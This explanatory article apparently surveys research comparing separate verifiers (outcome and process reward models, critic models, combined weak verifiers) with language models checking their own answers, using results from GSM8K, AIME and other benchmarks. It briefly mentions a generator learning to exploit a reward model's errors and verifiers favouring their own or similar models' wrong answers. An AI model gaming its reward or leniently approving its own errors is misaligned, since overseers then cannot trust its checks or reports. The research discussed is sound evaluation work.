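# Separate verifiers and self-checking: when process reward models, critic models and combined weak verifiers do better than a model checking its own work

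## What is being compared when a separate verifier is set against self-checking?

A large language model's solution to a problem can be fluent and detailed whether or not it is correct, so researchers have added a stage that checks the answer after the model writes it. The model that writes the answer is the generator. A verifier is anything that scores an answer, or judges it correct or incorrect, without seeing the reference answer. In self-checking, the verifier uses the generator's own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), while a separate verifier uses different ones.

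In reinforcement learning for reasoning, "verifier" also often means a program that compares a final answer with a known solution. *OPV* (2025) uses "outcome-based verifier" in this sense. Such a program cannot check an answer to a question that has no known solution.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built an early and influential separate verifier, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned (further trained) a GPT-3 model on GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. At test time, the system generated 100 new solutions and returned the one that the second model scored highest. This brought roughly the same improvement as using a model thirty times larger. However, the baseline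 was a fine-tuned model answering once. The study didn't test a generator checking its own work, and much of the later literature also lacks that comparison.

### The kinds of verifier

The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to a whole solution. An ORM's training labels usually depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning is labelled correct.

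A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one on 800,000 human labels of individual steps. They multiplied the step scores to get a score for the whole solution, which represents the probability that every step is right. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a solution score of 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.3, the solution score drops to 0.25.

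ORMs and PRMs of this kind output only a score, whereas a generative verifier reasons in text before giving its verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a GSM8K problem about a man who replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Two services cost $10 each, less 20% for the bundle. The solution being checked treats $10 as the price of the pair, so it charges $8 instead of $16. A conventional reward model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier wrote out the steps, found the mistake and scored it 0.0015, which is the probability of the word "Yes" averaged over many written checks. This is one example chosen to make the point, but it shows how writing out the steps can help a verifier catch an error.

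A prompted judge does the same job without special training. It is an off-the-shelf model that is asked whether the answer is correct. A critic model writes a critique that names specific errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic built at OpenAI that attaches its comments to quoted passages of the code under review. Researchers call a reward model or prompted judge a weak verifier when its scores are informative but often wrong.

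These names describe what a verifier is used for more than what kind of model it is. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a single framework as a PRM to choose an agent's next action and as an ORM to choose among finished answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model prompted to judge only the outcome may still go through the steps in its reasoning. The label therefore doesn't establish how a verifier reaches its verdict or which skill an evaluation has measured. Telling right final answers from wrong ones and finding the faulty step are different abilities, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) asks for separate figures on each.

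### Separateness comes in degrees

Self-checking and separate verification look like two boxes, but real systems lie along a scale.

In the least separate form of checking, the model checks its work within the same response. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. He defines the "blind spot" as the proportion of accuracy lost when the error is in the model's own turn. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open-source models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

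These errors were planted, which weakens the case for moving the check elsewhere. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Perhaps they lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, wherever the mistakes appeared.

A checker is more separate when the same model judges the answer in a fresh prompt, with no record of how it was produced. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. The study scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that get reported. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, significantly higher than the 21.7% for a second review in the original session.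 A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse than the fresh review, so it is unclear whether a fresh context improves on a single review in the old one. This is a small preprint by a single author, who excluded one run because he could not confirm that its records were unedited model output.

The next kind of verifier is a model trained for checking from the same starting checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights) as the generator. Many of the best-known separate verifiers are of this kind. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned both their large generator and their large reward models from the base version of GPT-4. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in the same study also share a checkpoint. Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and verifier separate to prevent overfitting, but noted that the two could in principle be combined. *Learning to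 Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) does something close to that, alternating between training one model to solve problems and training it to verify its own solutions. This is self-checking by the definition above, but the model has had the kind of training that usually distinguishes a separate verifier. When a verifier like CriticGPT does better than a model from the same checkpoint that wasn't trained to check, the reason may be the training rather than the use of a separate model.

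The verifiers furthest from self-checking are another model of the same family and a model of another family. A different model might be expected to make different mistakes, but the evidence is that this is only partly true, even for a strong model from a rival company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they agree on the wrong answer more often if they share a developer or a base architecture, and also if both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that prompted judges give higher scores to models that resemble them (an average correlation of 0.84), and that some of this favour remained after adjusting for accuracy.

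Replacing the reviewer also changes several things at once. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 artifacts to reviewers from other developers. GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly in F1 from Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than same-model review. One fresh-session Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two Claude reviews, but the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews did. The experiment cannot show whether the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews came from GPT-5.4 being a different model or a better reviewer.

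### What the verdict is for

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so a verifier that scores every answer far too high can still do well. In rejection sampling, the generator keeps writing answers until the verifier accepts one, so the threshold for acceptance also has to be right. A third use is to weight a vote among the answers by their scores.

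In step-by-step search, the verifier's scores for unfinished solutions determine which ones to continue. Checking that the steps so far are correct doesn't settle this, because correct steps may not lead to a correct answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) makes this objection to using ordinary reward models to guide the search.

A critique can also go to a human reviewer. A score is little use to a reviewer who wants to know what is wrong, but a comment on a particular line is useful even if other comments are mistaken, because the reviewer can delete those. McAleese and colleagues tested this by giving contractors a draft critique from the model to edit.

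The last use is as a training reward, where the generator learns to produce answers that score well. Step scores give denser feedback than a single score at the end, but *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a PRM is a learned model and the generator may learn to exploit its errors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* also warns that evaluation is circular if the same family of judges supplies the reward and then grades the final result.

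### The baselines

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, with no checking stage. It may still reflect some self-checking. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in public training data. The median example has none in ordinary instruction datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of text written by reasoning models. A model trained on text like this is likely to recheck its work unasked, and any verifier added afterwards has to improve on a pass@1 that already reflects that rechecking.

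Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples N answers and keeps the most common final answer. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K samples is correct, which is the upper limit for any method that selects among them. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives 42 six times, 36 three times and 40 once, and the right answer is 36. Majority voting picks 42, but the question still counts as solved under Pass@10 because a correct answer was sampled, and a good verifier could select it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation-verification gap as Pass@K minus the accuracy that the selection method reaches. This is the share of questions for which the system produced a correct answer but didn't select it.

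### Why rejecting wrong answers counts for so much

Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Verifier gain, a measure that Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced, is precision minus the generator's accuracy without a verifier. If the generator is right with probability p, then

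precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

verifier gain = precision − p

If a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.5, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 54 out of 74, or about 73%, a gain of 13 points. If the TNR is 0.2 instead, the verifier accepts the same 54 correct answers but 32 wrong ones, and accuracy among the accepted answers is about 63%, a gain of only about 3 points, even though the verifier recognises correct answers as well as before.

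A verifier's accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. The table keeps the 60% generator and adds two verifiers with the same accuracy as the first.

| TPR | TNR | Verdicts that are right | Answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 74% | 74% | 73% | 13 points |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 62% | 86% | 63% | 3 points |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 74% | 86% | 70% | 10 points |
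| 0.7 | 0.8 | 74% | 50% | 84% | 24 points |

Three of these verifiers agree with the truth 74% of the time, yet their gains range from 10 to 24 points. The gains differ because acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR / (1 − TNR). Raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1.0 increases that factor by only a ninth, while raising the TNR from 0.5 to 0.9 increases it fivefold. A lenient checker is therefore of little use, and a model that tends to approve its own work could agree with the truth fairly often and still add almost nothing.

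The strict verifier in the last row rejects 18 correct answers in every 100, and the generator must write two answers on average to get one accepted. When correct answers are rare, as on hard problems, rejecting the only correct one can do more harm than accepting a few wrong ones.

The formula can also overstate the gain from resampling when problems differ in difficulty. If the generator always gets one problem right and another wrong, its accuracy is 50%, and the first verifier in the table gives a precision of 64% over the pooled answers. That improvement is real if the system can leave a question unanswered. But if it must resample until an answer passes, it still ends up with one right answer and one wrong answer, an accuracy of 50%. Lu and colleagues assume that the generator has some chance of success on every problem, which rules out this extreme case but not cases close to it. Zhou,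 Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, avoid the problem by computing the accuracy of accepted answers within each problem and then averaging over problems, so the gains in the two studies are not quite the same quantity.

### A win over what?

Lightman and colleagues found that their PRM beat both an ORM and majority voting. This does not show that a separate verifier is better than letting the model check itself, because majority voting only counts how often each final answer appears and never examines a solution. If one answer in a pool is right and the other nine share a mistake, voting will always return the mistake, whereas the generator might notice it when asked to reread the solutions. Finding out whether it would notice requires a test in which it tries. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who combine many weak verifiers, likewise report their gains over Pass@1, majority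 voting and a plain average of the verifiers' scores.

Comparing a trained critic with human reviewers also does not show whether it is better than the general model it was trained from. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but so did ordinary ChatGPT when McAleese and colleagues merely prompted it for a critique. The informative comparison is between CriticGPT and ChatGPT.

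Papers sometimes report a self-check under another name. Zhang and colleagues include a prompted judge among their baselines, and for maths problems that judge was Gemini 1.0 Pro. On GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro also wrote the solutions, so when their trained 9-billion-parameter verifier beat the judge on the same pool of solutions, it beat the generator checking its own work in a fresh prompt. This is close to a direct comparison between a separate verifier and self-checking, although the verifier was trained on this kind of problem and the judge was not, and both models come from Google.

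The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) argues that many papers on self-correction lack the experiments needed to answer the question they imply, and research on separate verifiers has much the same problem. A fair test would give both checkers the same candidate answers, the same rule for choosing among them, and the same amount of computation, since a verifier that reads each answer 32 times has an advantage over a model that rereads its work once.

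## How well does a model check its own answers, and does another model do better?

In 2023, several research groups reported that a language model could improve its answers by reviewing them. They used a loop of prompts that told the model to answer, look for problems in its answer, and then answer again using what it found. This method needs no training and no other model, so if it worked, there would be much less reason to build a separate verifier.

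### Self-correction without the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of the reported gains from self-correction to the rule for stopping. Two earlier studies stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the reference answer, so the model never had the chance to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with the reference answer and then without it, letting the model decide whether to change its answer. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that need several facts combined). The table gives accuracy in percent.

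| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Loop with reference answer | Loop without it, one round | Loop without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
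| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Without the reference answer, no score improved and most fell. GPT-4's scores come from samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA), so a fall of two or three points amounts to only a few questions. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, and its fall from 75.8% to 38.1% is far too large to be due to chance.

The gains with the reference answer are also less impressive than they look. CommonSenseQA gives five options per question. A program that replaced GPT-3.5's wrong answers by guessing at random among the options not yet ruled out would fix about half of them in two tries, raising accuracy to about 88%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so most of its gain could have come from being told that its answer was wrong.

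On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often made a correct one wrong than a wrong one correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. Some of the lost accuracy also seems to come from the prompt. Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) fell from 62.0% to 43.5% accuracy on GSM8K after one round of being asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain. None of the three prompts that Huang's team tried on Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo did better than a single answer with no self-checking.

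Huang and colleagues found two more sources of apparent improvement. The first was an incomplete initial prompt. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made it clear that every concept had to appear. When Huang and colleagues put that instruction in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts before self-correction and 75.1% after it. The second source was extra sampling. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses in total, but majority voting over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

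### Judging and repairing are different abilities

When a model checks and revises its own answers, a wrong final answer could mean that it missed its mistake or that it spotted the mistake but failed to fix it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) separated these two failures in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using tasks where a short program can check any proposed solution with certainty. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, it must plan a series of moves to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

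GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if the verdict was negative, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's verdicts with the program's. Each figure is the percentage of the 100 problems solved.

| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says right or wrong | Program names first error | 15 fresh samples, program selects | Majority vote of 15 |
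|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Self-checking helped in plain Blocksworld and did harm everywhere else. In the two worst cases, the harm came from rejecting correct answers, not from leniency. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so its true positive rates were about 4% and 3%. It then replaced those solutions with worse ones until the rounds ran out. Yet 79.6% of its Mystery Blocksworld verdicts were right, because most of the plans were wrong and it rejected nearly everything.

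GPT-4's written critiques were no better than its verdicts. In graph colouring, it described links that did not exist. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct, so it sometimes calculated the right value and still rejected the expression.

In three of the four tasks, asking the same question again without feedback worked about as well as naming the error the program had found. Stechly and colleagues therefore credit most of the improvement to having enough guesses and a reliable checker. Blocksworld fits this explanation less well, because naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while fresh samples reached only 68%.

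These results don't show that another language model would check answers better than GPT-4 did. The program is never wrong, so its results show how much a perfect check helps. In graph colouring, using a perfect check to select from 15 fresh samples (Pass@15) scored 40%, while the self-checking loop finished at 2%.

### Many samples and many checks

Both of these studies used models from 2023, and in both, the model's review determined whether it abandoned an answer. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, got good results by using self-checking to choose among many answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and then judged each answer up to 50 times, in separate conversations. The system averaged those verdicts to score each answer and returned the one with the highest score. Because the model never revised an answer, it could not turn a correct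 one into a wrong one.

The table shows how many questions each method got right. AIME is a difficult American school competition, MATH is a set of competition problems, and LiveBench is a collection of newer questions.

| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
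| Self-checking, no comparison of answers | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Self-checking with comparison | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash checks Pro's answers | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |

Self-checking with comparison beat majority voting on all four benchmarks. These are single runs, and a lead of four questions on AIME or seven on MATH is weak evidence, but the leads on the two LiveBench sets are larger. Zhao and colleagues also say that the method makes Gemini 1.5 Pro outperform o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. That claim is weaker because it relies on published scores for o1-preview, and when they ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 77% on LiveBench Reasoning, against 69% for self-checking.

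On one AIME problem, the model's own checks identified a correct answer that majority voting would have missed. Of the 200 answers, 124 were "1" and only one was the correct "601". Over repeated checks, the correct solution scored 0.98 and the popular wrong answer scored 0.36. The best-scoring wrong answer got 0.76, so the model could easily have accepted it on a single verdict, but with 50 verdicts the gap between the top two scores is fairly clear.

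Comparing answers also helped. If the three top-scoring candidates disagreed and their scores were within 5% of each other, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. Each time, it looked for the point where the two solutions diverged and decided which was right there. Without this step, self-checking on MATH did slightly worse than majority voting. The top three candidates had an average score of nearly 90%, so the model was approving too many solutions. Comparing two solutions directly gave it a specific place to look for the error.

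Rewriting each solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas before the check had a smaller effect. On 120 solutions to only six AIME problems, the model rejected 7% of correct solutions instead of 11%, and accepted 7% of wrong ones instead of 12%. On MATH, both improvements were 2 percentage points or less.

More surprisingly, the model got better at selecting correct answers as the pool grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that might fool the checker. Zhao and colleagues tested this only on questions where the pool contained at least one correct answer, and left out those that voting already solved. Their explanation is that some correct solutions are better written than others, and a larger pool is more likely to include one that is easy to verify.

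Answering one AIME question with this self-checking method takes an estimated 130 million output tokens, which cost about $650 at the prices of the time. A cheaper preliminary round of checks reduces that to about $200. The method also often fails to select a correct answer when it has one. On LiveBench's spatial puzzles, at least one of 200 sampled answers was correct for 95.6% of questions (Pass@200), but self-checking selected a correct answer for only 46.7%.

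The last row of the table compares self-checking with a separate verifier, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is a smaller and much cheaper model from the same family as Pro. The system got fewer questions right on every benchmark when Flash checked Pro's answers than when Pro checked its own, so using a different model didn't make up for Flash being weaker. Using Flash did cut the cost to about $12 a question, which might still make it the better choice for someone with a limited budget.

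A verifier from another company can also accept many wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues took difficult cases left over from their Gemini experiments and gave them to other models with a simple prompt. GPT-4o rejected 31.0% of Gemini's wrong answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 22.5%, only slightly more than the 20% they report for random guessing. The reasoning model o1-preview rejected 68.8%. The researchers picked these cases by hand because they were hard, so the results are a poor guide to how well the models check ordinary answers.

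### Checking oneself, a relative or a stranger

Saad-Falcon and colleagues included one self-verification baseline in their work on weak verifiers, but Lu and colleagues focused on comparing self-checking with checking by another model. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks: GSM8K, AIME, CommonSenseQA, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, two groups of subjects from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and three synthetic tasks (Sudoku, matrix multiplication and the logic problem 3SAT). Each verifier was given the question and an answer, reasoned in text, and then labeled the answer correct or incorrect.

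The main comparison uses 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Lu and colleagues then averaged each model's verifier gain separately for these three kinds of pairing.

Self-checking gave the smallest gains, checking by another model in the same family gave somewhat larger ones, and checking by a model from a different family gave the largest. The paper reports these gains mainly in plots, so it gives no single figure for how many points a change of family adds. The study also tested the calculated gains by actually resampling answers with all 144 pairings of 12 of the models, allowing the generator up to ten attempts. The measured improvements followed the calculated ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

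In the same study, models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. As solving ability rose, models accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, and slightly fewer of those from other families. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the two families trained for reasoning. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something from self-checking.

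Part of this pattern may come from differences in generator accuracy. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.5 for every generator adds about 4 points when the generator is right 90% of the time, and about 14 points when it is right 50% of the time. A strong model that checks itself has little room to improve its answers, whereas the answers it checks from other families include those of much weaker models. This difference roughly evens out over the whole set of models, because every model serves as both generator and verifier, but it doesn't for the strongest ones. Comparing their self-checking with their cross-family checking therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of using a verifier from another family. The rise in the share of errors accepted is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how many errors there are, although a strong model's remaining errors may be unusually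 convincing to any verifier.

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions, which had not been trained to reason at length. The training improved average problem-solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers, lowered the gain from self-checking, and raised the gain from checking other families' answers, especially for Qwen3. But a model that solves far more problems leaves fewer errors for any verifier to catch, so some of the drop in self-checking gain would have happened even if the models had stayed as good at rejecting their own wrong answers.

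The family labels are also imprecise. The study's DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its own reasoning model, so pairing one with a Qwen2.5 model counts as cross-family even though the two share ancestry. If that ancestry matters, such pairs would make the measured difference between families smaller than the true one.

The gains also depended on the task, and were larger on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME than on tests of factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than completing it, but someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't confirm it either. Self-checking added little on any of the nine benchmarks.

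### Two explanations for weak self-checking

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check their work as they answer. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

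This fits the explanation but is a weak test of it. The search shows only that a phrase occurs, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything or catching an error. The comparison also rests on four families that differ in many other ways. A better test would be to stop a reasoning model from rechecking while it solves the problem, then measure whether a separate self-check becomes useful. The study did not include this test.

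They also suggest that verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own. To test this more directly, they converted every solution from 12 of the models into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) and measured the average similarity between each pair of models' solutions. The more similar the verifier's solutions were to the generator's, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across model families. Verifier gains also tended to be smaller when the solutions were more similar across families, but gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

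The analysis excluded each model's pairing with itself because one data point per model was too few. The result therefore supports a claim about self-checking only by extension. If similar models are lenient with each other, a model should be most lenient with itself. The correlation also doesn't show that the resemblance causes the leniency. Two models trained on similar data may write alike and also lack the same knowledge. The verifier would then accept an error, whatever its style, because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it.

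### Do models prefer their own errors?

To test whether a model is especially bad at catching its own errors, researchers need to give the same wrong answers to several verifiers and allow for the differences between them. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular abnormality. They tested six small models that accept both images and text and have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. When these models judged their own answers in a fresh prompt, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

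That figure alone doesn't show a preference, because a lenient verifier would accept everyone's errors. So Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had all six judge every one of them, without saying which model had written it. This gave 122,364 verdicts. They analysed them with a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that estimates the effect of interest while allowing for differences between groups in the data. In outline, it is:

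log-odds of acceptance = verifier + generator + dataset + own-error effect for that verifier + random terms

The verifier term accounts for some models being more lenient than others. The generator term accounts for some models making more convincing mistakes, which Lu and colleagues' comparison does not account for. The dataset term covers differences among the five sets of questions. The random terms account for particular questions and inputs where errors are easy to accept, and for questions that are hard for a given verifier to judge. The own-error effect is the remaining difference when the verifier and the generator are the same model.

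All six verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The odds of accepting it were from 2.32 times as high (for Lingshu-7B) to 8.53 times as high (for MedGemma-1.5-4B). The probabilities differ by less than the odds. If a verifier would accept a certain error from another model half the time, it would accept its own about 70% of the time at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

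Even with these controls, some of the measured effect could come from the verifier not knowing the right answer rather than from a preference for its own work. A verifier's own wrong answers are all to questions it got wrong, while the other models' wrong answers include many to questions it can answer. It should find those errors easier to reject, whoever made them. The random term for each question and verifier absorbs some of this difference, but a standard statistical model of this kind assumes that its random terms are unrelated to whether the answer is the verifier's own, and here they almost certainly are related.

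Jin and colleagues also used a smaller set of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, to test whether verifiers accept their own answers more often regardless of correctness. After adjustment, the verifiers accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers about 10 points more often than other models' correct ones. The difference between those two gaps was 7.09 points (95% confidence interval 2.21 to 11.97). The verifiers therefore seem to favor their own answers in general, and the bias appears stronger for wrong answers.

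The evidence that it is stronger for errors is weak. The average difference would be about 3 points without Gemma-4-E4B, which had a difference of 26 points. Two of the six models showed a difference in the opposite direction, and no single model's result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Another experiment suggests that much of the problem arises before the model sees the answer it has to judge. Jin and colleagues took wrong answers and had the same model solve the problem again with the old answer hidden. In 79.0% of cases it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it, and in a related analysis only about 8% of the new answers were correct. Hiding who wrote an answer, or hiding the answer itself, can't help much if the model misreads the scan in the same way each time. Tsui found similar results with text, where models rarely caught their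 own naturally occurring mistakes even when he presented them as someone else's.

A generator is a poor judge of its own errors whether the cause is preference or shared gaps in knowledge, but the cause matters when choosing another model to replace it as the verifier. A verifier from another family might not have the preference but still have the same gaps.

These findings may not fully carry over to other subjects or larger models. Jin and colleagues also tested five of their models on ordinary images, and these models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often than they did on medical images. Like Lu and colleagues, they studied off-the-shelf models, not models trained to verify themselves or frontier models judging their own proofs.

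They did get a better check from the same weights with a method called MirageCheck, which re-examines each answer the model has accepted. The model first solves the problem again without seeing that answer. If the new answer differs, the model writes a neutral question about the visual detail that would decide between the two. It answers that question from the image with both earlier answers hidden, then decides which of them the observation supports. Zhao and colleagues similarly had Gemini look for the point where two solutions diverge, so both methods use a disagreement between answers to choose what to check.

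MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5% on average and raised balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, from about 55.5% to 61.2%. Guessing would give 50%. Jin and colleagues then tested ordinary self-checking and MirageCheck in a five-round self-correction loop like the ones from 2023. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checking. MirageCheck prevented that loss but brought no real improvement, with accuracy ending at 41.3%.

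## How do process reward models work, and what did they win against?

Lu's and Jin's teams tested general-purpose models with only a prompt telling them how to check an answer. A process reward model (PRM) instead learns to check by training on solutions in which each step is labeled. Most tests compare PRMs with majority voting and outcome reward models (ORMs). PRMs won clearly in the best-known of these tests, but by less, or not at all, in some later ones.

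### From labelled steps to a chosen answer

The generator puts each step of its solution on a new line, so a program can split the solution into steps for labelling. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if it had to be undone to reach the right solution. Every step before the mistake got the label "correct", and the mistake and every step after it got "incorrect".

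The PRM is a language model that outputs a probability at the end of each step instead of writing text. If y is the step's label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and r is the probability that the PRM gives to "correct", training reduces the total over all steps of

loss = −[y × log r + (1 − y) × log(1 − r)]

Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. A score of 0.99 on an incorrect step adds 4.6, whereas a score of 0.6 adds 0.9.

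At test time, the PRM scores every step of N new solutions. A solution's score is either the product of its step scores or the lowest of them, and best-of-N returns the highest-scoring solution. Uesato and colleagues instead added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer and picked the answer with the largest total. This weighted vote lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

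The product and the minimum can rank solutions differently, because the product falls as a solution gets longer. A twelve-step solution that scores 0.95 on every step has a product of 0.54 and a minimum of 0.95. A three-step solution with scores of 0.97, 0.97 and 0.70 has a product of 0.66 and a minimum of 0.70. The short solution ranks higher by product, and the long one ranks higher by minimum. For their own PRM, Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the two rules.

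One problem that Uesato and colleagues reproduce shows how a PRM's labels differ from an ORM's. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model first calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12.

The answer is right, so an ORM's training data would mark the whole solution correct. A PRM's training data would mark the first step correct and the second incorrect. Suppose a trained PRM scores these steps 0.97 and 0.15, and scores the steps of another solution, which does the same sums with a sensible explanation, 0.97 and 0.95. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.15 and 0.92, so the PRM picks the sound solution. But both solutions answer 12, so this better choice doesn't raise the PRM's score on a test that checks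 only final answers.

### Final answers and reasoning on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps (process supervision) with feedback on final answers (outcome supervision). They used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems the system answers incorrectly. Reasoning error is the share of solutions with correct final answers in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

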